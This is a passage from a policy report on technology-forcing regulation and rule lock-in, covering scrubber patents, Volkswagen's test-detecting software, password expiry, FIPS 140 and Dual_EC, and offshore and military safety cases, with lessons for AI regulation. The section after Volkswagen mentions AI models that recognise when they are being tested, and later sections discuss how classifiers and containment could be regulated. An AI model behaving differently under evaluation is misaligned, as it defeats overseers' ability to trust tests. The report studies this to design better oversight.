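The first part shrinks as the patent ages and the second grows as the idea spreads. The weight starts at 0.22, peaks at 0.48 after four years and then declines. The sum of the weighted patents is the stock of knowledge for that year. Popp then estimated how a scrubber's removal rate depended on the stock of knowledge when the plant installed it, allowing for the regulations the plant faced, the sulphur in its coal and the price of cleaner coal. He also counted patents from 1990 onwards a second time, as a separate stock, to see whether they had an additional effect.

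They did. Each unit of post-1990 knowledge went with a removal rate about 0.05 percentage points higher, so one new patent at its peak was worth:

0.05 × 0.48 = 0.024 percentage points

Inventors obtained about 66 such patents a year, and a year's patents together raised the share of pollution removed by about 1.6 percentage points. Going from 90% to 91.6% removal cuts the remaining pollution by 16%. Before 1990, a year's patents added about 0.02 points, effectively nothing.

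The older patents did save money. Four years after it was granted, a typical pre-1990 patent cut a plant's running costs by about $4,000 a year, against an average of $3 million. Popp estimated that one patent saved the industry about $6 million over its lifetime, around four times what American companies spent on research per patent. The newer patents saved somewhat more per plant and also improved pollutant removal.

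Of the 41 scrubbers that plants built under the 1977 rule, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulfur dioxide and only 17% removed 95% or more. Of the 26 scrubbers from the 1990s that were free of the earlier federal standards, 73% removed 95% or more. The 1977 rule allowed utilities to buy better scrubbers, but they had no reason to, because they earned nothing for removing more.

Popp tested whether the earlier inventions had been good at removing pollution all along but had gone unused until the market rewarded them. He changed the weights so that a patent had its greatest effect after 17 years, which meant the inventions of the late 1970s would peak in the mid-1990s. These inventions still made almost no difference.

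The study covers only 26 scrubbers, a small sample. Its method assigns the same stock of knowledge to every scrubber installed in the same year, so it cannot fully separate the effect of patents from that of anything else that changed steadily during the 1990s. The 1990 law also offered extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90% of sulfur dioxide, which encouraged scrubbers more than permit trading alone would have.

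Even so, this is the clearest evidence so far for the fourth step of the lock-in argument, that research into better methods loses its reward. Research continued, but the rule directed it towards cheaper compliance and away from cleaner air. The rule also prevented power stations from using western coal instead of a scrubber, so its percentage requirement, though formally neutral between technologies, in effect required scrubbers.

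The market rewarded emissions cuts whether or not they involved new technology. In 1995 about 55% of the cut came from switching fuels, mostly to low-sulphur coal, which required no invention by the utilities and had become cheaper to ship after railway deregulation. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) reports that trading cut pollution more cheaply than conventional rules would have, but saved less than expected, partly because some plants bought expensive scrubbers when cleaner coal would have been enough.

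The older rules deserve some credit too, because even a crude rule can start research that would not happen without regulation. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, notes that the industry had predicted bankruptcies from the early scrubber requirements, which turned out to be inexpensive. The EPA helped by paying part of the cost of three pilot plants that tested rival designs. Patent data in a review that Hounshell co-wrote show that inventions to control nitrogen oxides from power stations in Japan, Germany and the United States came only after strict regulation.

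### The Porter hypothesis

In the 1990s, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School and Claas van der Linde generalized from cases like these, arguing that well-designed environmental rules prompt firms to find improvements they had overlooked. In one of their examples, the manufacturer 3M had to cut its solvent emissions by 90% and found that it could coat products with water-based solutions instead. In 1997, the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer split the claim into three versions, and the evidence differs greatly from one to another.

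Most studies support the weak form, which holds only that regulation stimulates some kinds of innovation. Jaffe and Palmer found that when an American industry's compliance costs rose by 10%, its research spending later rose by about 1.5%, but they found no significant effect on its total patents. Brunnermeier and Cohen (2003) found a small increase in environmental patents, about 0.04% for each extra $1 million an industry spent on pollution control. The weak form does not imply that anyone is better off, because a firm may have moved its engineers from more useful work.

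The narrow form, which is the version relevant to lock-in, is that flexible rules that set outcomes stimulate more innovation than rules that prescribe methods. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) tested it with survey answers from about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries and found qualified support. Popp's scrubber evidence and the car patents are also consistent with it, although the patents show only that a strict performance rule can work, not that a prescriptive one would have done worse. Hart cautions that the level of the target also matters. American fuel economy standards were so loose in the 1990s and 2000s that carmakers used improvements in engine efficiency to increase power and weight instead of reducing fuel use.

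Under the strong form, innovation more than repays the cost of compliance. Lanoie and colleagues found no support for this. Environmental research improved factories' business results, but strict regulation reduced them by more. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) estimated that tighter air quality rules lowered the productivity of polluting American factories by about 4.8%. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined 103 studies of regulation and competitiveness and found that the most common result was no significant effect. Positive results were more likely for whole countries or regions than for single firms, which could mean that the benefits reach firms other than those that pay to comply.

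Even if the strong form fails, regulation can still be justified, because cleaner air is worth having at some cost. But lawmakers should not then expect a safety rule to pay for itself.

The catalytic converter is famous partly because it worked, but technology-forcing can also fail. In 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of their 1998 sales zero-emission vehicles, rising to 10% by 2003. Batteries were not good enough, and the state had to scale the programme back. Hart calls the mandate an overreach that led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but little vehicle development. *Complexity and Anticipatory Socio-Behavioral Assessment of Government Attempts to Induce Clean Technologies* finds at best partial success for that mandate and for those on digital television and efficient light bulbs.

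### Volkswagen and the fixed test

The effectiveness of an emissions limit depends on the test used to enforce it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported the emissions of diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test.

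The official test ran cars on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, with the steering wheel still. In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected these conditions and ran the emission controls fully only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in penalties. It also spent much more on buying back and repairing cars.

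Volkswagen got around a limit on nitrogen oxides that was neither old nor lax. It knew exactly what the test would be and exploited that, much as banks adjusted the risk estimates that set their capital requirements. The EPA had dealt with a similar problem in 1998, when it settled with seven makers of truck engines whose software saved fuel on the motorway but caused extra pollution that the standard test did not pick up. After that, the agency still relied mainly on predictable tests for cars.

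After the scandal, regulators changed the test and left the limit alone. The EPA told manufacturers within days that it would also test cars under conditions it would not disclose in advance. The European Union, whose officials had been preparing a road test since 2011, made new models pass one from September 2017. At first a diesel car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road:

2.1 × 80 = 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre

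That was a concession to the industry, but also a large improvement. A 2014 study had found that modern European diesels emitted on average about seven times the limit in real driving, so the problem went well beyond one company. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

The gap between laboratory and road emissions came to light because exhaust is easy to measure, so a university team with a modest budget could check it by driving the cars. No equally simple check exists for AI models that recognise when they are being tested.

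### Could a law force AI safety technology?

Hart lists twelve conditions that make firms more likely to respond to regulation by innovating, among them healthy competition, well-informed regulators and an expectation that limits will tighten. None guarantees success. For catastrophic risks from AI, the most important are a measurable outcome, a known direction of progress and a credible penalty.

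AI mostly lacks a harm that can be measured directly. Laboratories could weigh the pollutants in car exhaust, but developers have to predict the risk of an AI catastrophe, as nuclear operators do with reactor meltdowns, and specialists dispute the evaluations developers use. At a 2002 workshop that Coglianese and colleagues reported on, one participant feared that performance rules based on prediction would lead firms into "legitimate self-delusion", in which they interpret their own predictive models too favourably without quite lying.

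Some narrower outcomes are measurable, such as how many attempts to extract instructions for a biological weapon get past a developer's classifiers, or how many minutes pass between a model's misbehaviour and an alert. Engineers also have a fair idea of which approaches to pursue for these outcomes, as they did with catalysts in 1970. They have several research programmes for ensuring that a highly capable model does not pursue harmful aims of its own, but no agreed measure of progress. *Technology-forcing policies*, from the same blog and book, cites Gerard and Lave's warning that a government cannot force invention, and adds that forcing may lock in an inferior technology by narrowing the search too early.

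A government could credibly threaten to penalize AI developers, because few companies build frontier models and it could forbid a release. But it would face the same difficulty the EPA had with Detroit, since a government that depends on an industry for growth, or fears losing ground to another country, will hesitate to stop it. The Honda case suggests that a regulator gains leverage whenever a single developer shows that a safeguard works, because once Honda had met the limits, its competitors found it much harder to call them impossible.

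Missing the target would also do more harm with AI than it did with cars. When the car deadlines slipped by about six years, Americans breathed dirtier air for longer, but the government could still tighten the limits afterwards. If a developer missed a deadline for containing a dangerous model, a regulator might not get the chance to act later, unless the law also kept the model out of use until the developer met the requirement.

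The most promising target for technology-forcing rules is therefore a specific safeguard. A law might require classifiers to stop 99% of attacks drawn from a secret and changing set, and raise the figure every year. Developers would have a reason to invent better classifiers, and the secrecy would make it harder to cheat the test as Volkswagen did. But a developer could pass every year while its model became dangerous in a way the attacks did not cover.

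## Software security rules on passwords and cryptography

Computer security is the closest precedent for AI because attackers, unlike pollutants, adapt to the rules against them, and software firms often change their products every few weeks. Two of its rules have long histories. One required people to change their passwords regularly, and the other requires US federal agencies to use laboratory-tested encryption products.

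### Why people had to change their passwords

In 1985 a US Defense Department guideline advised organisations to let no password last longer than a year. It gave a formula for the chance that an attacker guesses a password before it expires:

P = L × R ÷ S

Here L is the password's lifetime, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make in a given time, and S is the number of possible passwords. Suppose someone makes ten guesses a minute at a random password of eight lower-case letters. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, such passwords, so the chance of success within a year is about 1 in 40,000. If the password expires after three months, the chance falls to 1 in 160,000. But the attacker can start again on the next password, so the chance of guessing at least one of them during the year hardly changes. Expiry mainly helps by ending an intruder's access sooner.

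The formula is now outdated. A thief who steals a poorly protected password file can test ten billion guesses a second, enough to try all 209 billion possibilities in 21 seconds. People also don't choose passwords at random, especially when they have to change them every few months.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large test of whether password expiry keeps out an attacker who knows an old password. The researchers obtained 51,141 password hashes, the scrambled versions that a computer stores, from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required a new password every three months. They cracked as many as they could with standard tools, and kept the 7,752 accounts in which they had recovered at least one password that the user later replaced.

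They then wrote a program that guesses a new password by making small changes to an old one, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or "dance#7" into "dance#78". They used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which changes the program should try first, and tested it on the rest. With unlimited guesses, it found 41% of the new passwords, in less than three seconds each on average. A login page usually allows only a few wrong guesses, but with a shorter list of changes the program still found the new password for 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average.

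The sample left out accounts whose passwords had resisted cracking. Even if the program had failed on every one of those, it would have broken about 31% of all the accounts:

41% × 7,752 ÷ 10,374 ≈ 31%

Expiry had some value, since it shut the program out of the other 59% of accounts in the sample. The researchers had no comparison group without expiry, so they could not tell whether expiry also led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place. In *Changing Passwords*, Schneier (2010) argued that choosing a good password mattered far more than changing it.

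### How the rule outlived the advice

NIST, the federal standards agency, reversed its position in June 2017 and said that organisations "should not" require regular password changes without evidence that someone had stolen the password. Bill Burr, who had written NIST's earlier password advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of it. The next revision, which changed "should not" to "shall not", took eight years. NIST released a second draft, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), in August 2024, and Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) published the final text in July 2025.

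NIST writes these guidelines for federal agencies, so many companies took their password rules from other documents.

| Date | Document | Position on regular changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Defense Department guideline | At least once a year |
| 2004 | Payment-card standard | Every 90 days |
| June 2017 | NIST guideline | Organisations should not require them |
| May 2019 | Microsoft's recommended Windows settings | No longer recommends a 60-day limit |
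| September 2020 | NIST's catalogue of security controls | No longer asks for a maximum password lifetime |
| January 2022 | White House memo | Agencies must stop requiring them within a year |
| March 2024 | New payment-card standard fully replaces the old one | Every 90 days only if a password is the sole check, with an alternative |
| July 2025 | NIST guideline | Organisations must not require them |

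The card companies wrote the payment-card standard, and banks impose it by contract on the shops whose payments they handle. A shop that followed NIST's advice in 2018 would have failed an item in its card-security assessment. It could propose a different safeguard, but it had to document the reasons and persuade the assessor, which was harder than changing the passwords.

Microsoft called password expiry "ancient and obsolete" when it stopped recommending it. It noted that auditors used its settings as a guide, so a company with better protections could be marked down for ignoring the old limit. Federal agencies had a similar problem because the NIST catalogue their auditors worked from still included a maximum password lifetime for three years after NIST changed its guideline. The 2022 memo suggests that many agencies were still enforcing expiry more than four years after NIST had advised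 against it.

Password expiry is therefore a clear case of lock-in through copies of a rule. NIST was slow to act on the evidence, but contracts and audit checklists kept the practice going for nearly seven years after it did. The harm is harder to judge because nobody has measured how many break-ins the old rule caused or prevented. It wasted people's time and encouraged predictable passwords, but it was only a minimum, so a company could also add a second login check or block common passwords.

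### Validation of cryptographic modules

For encryption, the original rule caused the problem. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that performs encryption and related tasks. Its maker pays an accredited laboratory to test it against a federal standard called FIPS 140, and a joint American and Canadian programme reviews the results. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reports more than 5,000 validated modules, of which over 1,000 are active. Federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need encryption to protect information. The programme treats data encrypted any other way as "unprotected plaintext", so agencies have no alternative to FIPS 140.

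Validation applies to a particular version of the code, so if the maker changes it, even to repair a security flaw, the laboratory's results may no longer cover it. In November 2007 developers found a flaw in the random-number generator of a validated module from OpenSSL, a free encryption library. They quickly wrote two patches, but Route Fifty's *Flaws found in OpenSSL encryption module* (2007) reported that a module with either patch would not count as validated until the programme approved the change. According to Linux Today's *When Worlds Collide*, approval could take four to six months. In the meantime, agencies had to choose between the validated module, which had a known flaw, and a patched one that officially provided no protection.

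The testing process had helped cause the flaw. Duchovni (2007) explained in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* that a laboratory can check a random-number generator only if its output is predictable, so the developers had added a special test mode. Testers examined that mode and did not notice that the normal mode was not taking in fresh randomness properly.

The conflict between patching and compliance is narrower than it sometimes appears. FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks commercial cloud services, mentions Heartbleed, a 2014 OpenSSL flaw, in its case for faster patching (*Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems*, 2024). But agencies could fix Heartbleed without a new validation because the flaw lay outside OpenSSL's validated module.

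### The queue and attempts to shorten it

Makers waited many months for validation. SafeLogic, which sells validated modules, put the queue at 7.5 months in May 2013 and ten months by that October in *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue*. The programme started accepting modules under a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020, but had validated only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. Lawlor (2025), speaking for a testing laboratory, estimated that modules spent 13 to 15 months in the queue.

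Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, acknowledge that testing and validation together could take up to two years, while software makers release new versions every few weeks or months. They blame the delay on a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation.

NIST tried several remedies. In 2024 it offered interim validations, which lasted two years instead of five. Their review was less rigorous, as atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* points out, so the programme gained speed partly by checking less. NIST has also built software that works out which requirements apply to a module, checks a submission for gaps and gives the laboratory instant feedback. It began adding these tools to the live programme in 2026. The first phase covers complete submissions of new modules. Celi and colleagues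 leave submissions that only fix a known flaw to a later phase, although delay is most dangerous for these.

The queue shrank from 244 modules in process in July (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 181 on 30 November (NIST's *Modules In Process List*). Only 13 of the modules shown were waiting for review to start, nine of them since late October or November. The other four belong to one manufacturer and have waited since 2025, possibly because a laboratory must pay a fee before review can begin.

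A review still takes months once it starts. SafeLogic submitted a module with encryption designed to resist quantum computers on 19 May 2026, according to *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026). More than six months later, NIST's list showed that reviewers and the laboratory were still resolving comments on it. Many other makers will need new validations as agencies adopt this kind of encryption, which could lengthen the queue again.

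FedRAMP more directly changed what counts as compliance. Under a policy adopted in January 2025, it generally prefers a patched module that has not yet been validated to a validated one with a known flaw (FedRAMP, 2025). A cloud company may follow a validated module's "update stream", meaning its latest patches, if it can show that major new versions go to the validation programme within six months. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps this option but excludes newly added algorithms, because no laboratory has tested them.

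FedRAMP keeps the independent test but lets companies repair the product while they wait. This probably does more for security than shortening the queue, because an attacker may exploit a flaw within days of its discovery, and no careful review is likely to be that fast.

### Dual_EC and the trouble with approved lists

FIPS 140 also relies on lists of approved algorithms. In June 2006 NIST approved four ways of generating random numbers, which encryption needs for its secret keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, had supplied one of them, Dual_EC.

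Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s and repeats two calculations, in which x means a point's horizontal coordinate:

output = x(s × Q), with 16 bits removed

next s = x(s × P)

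Whoever chose the points may know a number d for which P = d × Q. In that case:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

An attacker who knows d can take one output, try the 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply the resulting point by d. This gives the next secret number, which lets the attacker compute everything the generator will produce.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the Dual_EC random number generator stayed in a NIST standard despite repeated warnings. Researchers told NIST in March 2006 that the generator's output was measurably biased, and it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, but NIST approved it anyway. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly described a possible backdoor. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number needed to exploit it, and left Dual_EC in the standard.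 In September 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked documents indicating that the NSA had planted the weakness, dozens of commercial software libraries with validated generators still included Dual_EC. NIST then advised against using it and removed it from the standard in 2015.

Vendors did not have to use Dual_EC, because any of the standard's other three generators also met the requirement. In OpenSSL's validated module, a bug prevented Dual_EC from working at all, and nobody had noticed. The security company RSA did make Dual_EC the default in a widely sold library, and NIST's approval made that choice look respectable. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

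Dual_EC was worse than the alternatives from the start, so it was not a good method that became outdated. NIST's failure was taking six years to act on a public warning. Dual_EC was also dangerous in practice. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers found that they had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC, which could have let them read supposedly private traffic.

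### What happened without the rules

Approved lists exist because most programmers can't judge cryptography for themselves. Bernstein and colleagues criticize Dual_EC, but they also note that random number generators developers design in private usually prove unsafe once outsiders examine them. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues scanned the internet and worked out the private keys of about 0.5% of the secure web servers they found, mostly because devices had generated keys with too little randomness. Password storage could be just as bad. In 2009 a hacker stole 32 million passwords from RockYou, which had stored them in plain text.

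Laboratory testing catches many such mistakes. An early NIST survey of 164 modules found that testing had revealed security flaws in 80 of them before validation. NIST had an interest in showing that its programme worked, but some module makers agreed that it did. Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's difficult first validation, still credited the programme in *FIPS 140-2 Validation Revoked* with careful analysis that had identified a flaw.

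The rules can also force old methods out. *FIPS 140-2 X9.31 RNG transition ... still in transition* (Marquess, 2016) describes how validations once lasted indefinitely, but NIST later gave them expiry dates and began withdrawing modules that relied on an older random-number generator. An exclusive requirement is useful here because a company that would otherwise keep old encryption for another decade loses its federal customers if it does.

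NIST warns that validating a cryptographic module gives no assurance that a product uses it correctly. A company can therefore buy a validated module, use it incorrectly and still comply with a rule that requires validated modules.

### Copies of the encryption rule

The encryption requirement has spread well beyond the agencies it first covered. Defence contractors must meet it under their contracts, as SafeLogic's *NIST 800-171 Requirements for Validated Cryptographic Modules* explains. Security checklists also include it for individual products, and ATO Pathways' *The DBMS must implement NIST FIPS 140-2 or 140-3 validated cryptographic modules* reproduces one for databases.

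The conflict with patching came from the original rule, but these copies make it harder to fix. FedRAMP's exception applies only to cloud services, so the Defense Department had to make a separate allowance for contractors. Its 2024 cybersecurity rule lets them treat a patched module that has lost its validation as a temporary deficiency. A contractor whose customer has copied only the basic requirement may have no exception.

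An AI regulator that withdraws an outdated evaluation could face the same difficulty. Insurers, large customers and outside auditors, including the auditors AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord, may keep the old test on their checklists. The regulator would then need to tell them that it had withdrawn the test and what to accept instead.

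## Safety cases and box-ticking in offshore oil and military aviation

Critics of detailed rules often blame them for box-ticking. As a remedy, Britain has tried writing less detailed rules and making operators argue that their operations are safe. It required these arguments, called safety cases, from offshore oil companies in the 1990s and from its armed forces a decade later. The offshore safety record has been fairly good since then. In the air force, however, contractors and officials completed a safety case for a dangerous aircraft without dealing with its worst hazard, and 14 people died.

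### The Piper Alpha fire

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by the American company Occidental. Explosions and fires destroyed it on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, found that workers had shut down a pump for maintenance and replaced its safety valve with a cover that was not leak tight (summarised in Vielvoye, 1990). When a second pump stopped that night, the new shift did not know the valve was missing and tried to restart the first pump. Condensate, a light liquid that forms from natural gas, leaked out and exploded.

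Occidental had a paper permit system meant to prevent this. Nobody could work on equipment without a permit, so that one job would not endanger another. But managers took the absence of complaints as proof that the system worked. The fire-fighting equipment was also in poor condition. Scale had blocked many of the sprinkler heads, and Occidental had known about the problem for a long time.

Government inspectors had visited in June 1987 and June 1988 and missed faults that Cullen thought easy to find. He called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". The inspectorate was short of staff and had poor guidance.

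Cullen, a judge who had spent 13 months on the evidence, also criticised the rules. Many of them imposed solutions instead of setting objectives, and they had fallen behind the technology. He feared that firms would put compliance ahead of wider safety and that the rules would discourage sound innovations. These criticisms make up most of the lock-in argument. Yet the failures that Vielvoye describes did not come from following an outdated rule. A broken permit system and blocked sprinklers are dangerous however the industry is regulated, and a competent inspector could have found both.

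### What a safety case contains

New regulations took effect in 1993, and from the end of November 1995 nobody could operate an offshore installation in British waters without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, set out the main contents as head of HSE's new offshore division. The operator had to:

- identify every hazard that could cause a major accident
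- evaluate the risks, partly with numerical estimates
- show that it had reduced them, or would reduce them, to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable
- show that its system for managing safety was adequate and that independent auditors would examine it
- provide a refuge where people could survive while managers decided whether to evacuate

An operator could reject a precaution only if it proved that the cost was out of all proportion to the risk. HSE had to accept or refuse each safety case. Operators of hazardous plants on land only had to supply certain information, and some in the offshore industry argued unsuccessfully for the same treatment.

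Britain kept some detailed rules. Soon after the fire, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves or move existing ones to safer positions. Cullen himself recommended detailed requirements in some areas, such as enough lifeboat places for 150% of the crew.

The government also paid for much stronger oversight. Barrell's division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by 1994. Its budget was due to rise from £13 million to £35 million over four years. Britain changed the style of its rules and strengthened the regulator at the same time, so any later improvement could be due to either.

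### Accidents before and after

The first official assessment was HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). It examined 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. Expected deaths on these installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19:

(4 − 1.19) ÷ 4 ≈ 70%

These results came from models, not accident counts. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and HSE warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others gave more credit to Cullen's report.

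HSE's records are better evidence that the exercise was more than box-ticking. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented it. Operators responded by installing new equipment, improving their hazard analysis and adding fire protection on escape routes. Managers still complained about paperwork and inflexibility, and the regulations cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

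Later figures on leaks point the same way. Energy Voice reports a study led by University of Aberdeen academics, which found that releases of oil and gas fell by an average of 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age and type of installation. If that rate compounds over 16 years, the total fall is:

1 − 0.968^16 ≈ 41%

But the data start when the new regime was already almost fully in force, so they do not cover the period before it. The decline was also uneven. According to the campaign magazine Hazards, the more serious releases rose from 61 to 85 in the figures HSE published in December 2010. An industry representative quoted by Offshore Technology admitted that operators had cut maintenance too far in the 1990s, when they already had safety cases.

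Deaths have become rare. HSE (2022) counted four in the ten years to 2021, a figure that excludes helicopter crashes. No British platform has suffered a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, although this proves less than it seems to. Suppose that the old regime would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the 38 years to 2026 would still be:

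e^(−38 ÷ 25) ≈ 22%

Inspection results are less reassuring than the death count. The training company Astutis reports that nobody died in 2024, but that inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or worse. The weakest areas included maintenance and control of work, which includes permits, and both had failed on Piper Alpha.

HSE also revised the regulations in 2005 to remove unnecessary work for operators and for itself. TÜV Rheinland's *Deepwater aftermath* says this freed a significant share of HSE's staff for inspections, which HSE expected to do more for safety. Reading safety cases had evidently kept some inspectors from visiting platforms.

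### How the Nimrod safety case failed

The Nimrod MR2 was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s. A duct carrying very hot air ran through a bay where fuel could collect, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 increased the danger. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. The fire most likely started when overflowing fuel touched the hot duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic extinguisher. All 14 people on board died.

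The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002, and it had one for the Nimrod. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The inquiry's executive summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations let the danger through:

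- **BAE Systems**, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hot duct, listed as Hazard H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
- **The ministry's Nimrod team** had put a relatively junior person in charge. It did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing them off. It then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".
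- **QinetiQ**, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which gave those involved a new reason to examine H73. They finished the safety case a few months later. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

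Haddon-Cave's explanation was that almost everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. When people already believe a system is safe, they only have to document that conclusion. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in the work, and that very few of them knew the safety case existed. No one asked them about fuel near a hot pipe, which they might have noticed.

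Railway safety cases had the same faults. Cullen had recommended safety cases as a cure for box-ticking, and a decade later he led the inquiry into a 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London that killed 31 people. By then railway companies had to write safety cases too, and he found that many were bureaucratic documents that outside consultants had written mainly for compliance.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable". He proposed making them much shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming the system was safe. He also wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for front-line staff.

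The Nimrod had dangerous design faults for decades before anyone wrote its safety case, which then gave false reassurance about an aircraft that the air force would probably have flown anyway. A crude prescriptive rule might have done better. If the ministry had required a fire extinguisher wherever fuel could reach a hot duct, an inspector could have checked for one by opening the bay, whatever anyone believed about the aircraft's record. But such a rule protects people only from hazards that its drafters have thought of.

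### Deepwater Horizon and the copied plans

American offshore rules were more prescriptive than Britain's when the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. Federal rules specified equipment and how often to test it, but they neither required this pressure test nor explained how to carry it out. A duty to analyse the well's risks might have covered it.

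Oversight was also thin. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 installations in the Gulf. It also collected the government's revenue from drilling, which gave it a reason to encourage drilling.

The worst box-ticking came from a part of the regime that was not especially prescriptive. Each operator had to consider its own risks and write its own plan for dealing with a large spill. BP's plan for the Gulf listed walruses, which don't live there, among the animals to protect. It also named a turtle expert who had died several years before the regulator approved the plan. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, lawmakers pointed out that four other large oil companies had nearly identical plans from the same contractor, several of which also listed walruses. The regulator had approved all of them.

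Australia had a similar blowout eight months earlier under looser rules, which set objectives and left the methods to the operator. The Montara well, off the country's north-west coast, leaked for more than ten weeks. An official inquiry found that the responsible regulator had approved the company's plans with little scrutiny.

### How paperwork might displace safety work

One possible mechanism is limited attention. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team has 400 hours to assess 100 hazards, two of which could destroy the aircraft. If it treats them all alike, each gets four hours. If it spends only one hour on each minor hazard, it has much more time for each of the other two:

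(400 − 98) ÷ 2 = 151 hours

A regulator that checks only whether every entry is complete encourages the first approach. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the Nimrod exercise took resources away from actually managing safety.

Fear of blame may have a similar effect. After an accident, a thick file helps managers show that they took safety seriously, even if nobody used it. Haddon-Cave described consultants who padded reports to justify their invoices and to add what he called a "thud factor".

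Audits can then reward the padding. Checking that a company keeps a list of hazards is much easier than finding out whether the list is right. One witness told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors tended to follow "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Once managers know what auditors look at, they have a reason to put their effort there, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars to a known test.

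Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer a general theory of this behaviour. They distinguish "safety work", such as risk assessments and audits, from the prevention of injuries. An organisation can rarely prove that it is preventing injuries, so it offers evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that much of this work is a performance that may or may not make anyone safer. They also think organisations may need it, because a company that could not convince outsiders it was doing enough would have to stop operating. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for an Australian safety regulator, Provan (2020) suggested that useless procedures can even raise risk by worsening workers' attitudes to safety.

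The theory is plausible and fits the Nimrod closely, but it is a conceptual model and does not measure how much safety work is useless or how many accidents that useless work causes. The inquiries supply vivid observations, but only of organisations that had already failed. There are no public inquiries into safety cases that worked, such as one that led an engineer to move a fuel pipe. Crowding out certainly happens, but its overall size is unknown.

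### Where management-based rules have worked

Safety cases are a demanding form of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that such regulation can work well when firms differ so much that no single method suits them all and the regulator has difficulty measuring results directly. The regulator could instead prescribe a method if firms were alike, or set a limit if results were easy to measure.

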